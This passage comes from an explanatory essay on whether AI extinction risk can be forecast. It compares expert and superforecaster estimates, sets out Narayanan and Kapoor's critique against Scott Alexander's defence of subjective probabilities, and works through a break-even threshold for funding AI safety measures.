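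The estimate then depends on the forecaster's judgment, which a track record can't validate. These judgments also vary widely. A quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The written explanations contained a lot of speculation about what AI might do and hardly any quantitative models.

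Pooling estimates doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this bias to make estimates of AI risk too high. They reason that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that people worried about extinction are drawn to forecasting. The choice of respondents can produce high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found a median estimate of 70% among 89 people who had just attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

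A numerical estimate also seems more reliable than the feeling it is based on. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for an optimist. If officials use such a figure in a cost-benefit calculation, a 1% chance of losing billions of lives could justify almost any measure, including a halt to AI development. The difference between 1% and 0.01% therefore matters a great deal, but nobody can say which is closer to the right figure.

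They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and ignore surveys that simply average researchers' guesses. Governments should instead adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They accept forecasts of AI's test scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them.

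This is a strong argument against letting any single figure decide a costly policy, but it is less convincing as an argument for a particular policy. One reader of the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions would increase it. Their best answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. A government can use that principle to decide what to do when there isn't enough evidence, but the principle doesn't show that the risk is low.

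### Are words any better?

In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander defends putting probabilities on one-time events. Trips to Pluto and to the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely", but the Andromeda trip is less likely because it would require new physics. Anyone who wants to express such differences in words ends up inventing a scale of phrases, and percentages already provide a scale.

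*Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes a planner named Gray who believed that his imprecise language had contributed to a serious strategic blunder, and suggests that a number might have prevented it. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which follows research on forecasting political violence, reports that rounding geopolitical forecasts into a few broad categories makes them less accurate, whatever the forecaster's skill level. The finding supports distinguishing between, say, 20% and 25%, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell 0.4% from 3%.

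Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't necessarily show how much its author knows. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads. He says that someone who knew nothing about AI should put the chance that it destroys the world at 50%, and that most people object because they already know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts.

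The podcast episode *69 contra scott alexander on probability* disputes the idea that 50% represents ignorance. The idea is doubtful because, if ignorance meant 50% for every possibility, someone who knew nothing would give 50% each to AI ending the world first by war, first by disease and first by famine, which adds up to 150%. This doesn't undermine Alexander's broader point, because his own estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone before 2100 is 20%, not 50%.

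His best example is Samotsvety. When the group gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, the figure is useful because events it rates at 17% happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters arrive at similar numbers, and an oil trader who relied on its forecasts would make better decisions than one who guessed. For AI extinction, nobody can check whether the group's estimates are calibrated or whether relying on them improves decisions, and the gap between Samotsvety and the XPT superforecasters suggests that good forecasters don't arrive at similar numbers.

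Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. They object that the probabilities given for AI risk are unreliable, and Alexander's essay mostly answers a different objection. He does accept that people should be less confident in probabilities about AI than in those about impeachment.

### Deciding without agreeing on a number

Refusing to state a probability doesn't remove it from the decision. Karger told Rodriguez that decision-makers already rely on forecasts without saying so. A government weighing a safety measure can work out how likely the disaster has to be for the measure to pay off:

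threshold = cost/(share of the risk removed × loss if the disaster happens)

Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion and would cut the risk that AI kills 800 million people by a tenth. If the government values each life at $1 million, the programme is worth funding when the initial risk is above 0.0125%. A government that rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower, unless it doubts that the programme would work. The XPT superforecasters put the risk at 2.13% and the AI experts put it at 12%. Both estimates are far above 0.0125%, so officials could approve the programme without deciding which group to believe.

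*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* argues that people can choose sensibly without assigning probabilities. They should propose possible actions, look for flaws in each, and keep going until only one survives criticism. Good committees work roughly this way, and the method would expose a badly designed safety programme. But committees have deadlines, and if two options are still standing when the deadline comes, someone has to judge how much a remote danger should count.

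A threshold also depends on a guess about how much of the risk a programme would remove. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this share may not be well defined, because companies make AI more controllable as they improve their products, so nobody knows what the risk would be without any safety work. The loss is also so large that cheap measures are very easy to justify. Even at a risk of one in a million, the formula would justify spending $80 million.

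Forecasters with low estimates mostly did not treat them as a reason to do nothing. Karger called even 1%, the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, a large probability for such an event. When asked how they would divide extra money among the dangers, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share.

The superforecasters would not agree with the experts on every policy. A halt to AI development that cost $5 trillion and removed a tenth of the risk would be justified only if the risk exceeded 6.25%. The experts' estimate of 12% is above that threshold, but the superforecasters' 2.13% is below it.
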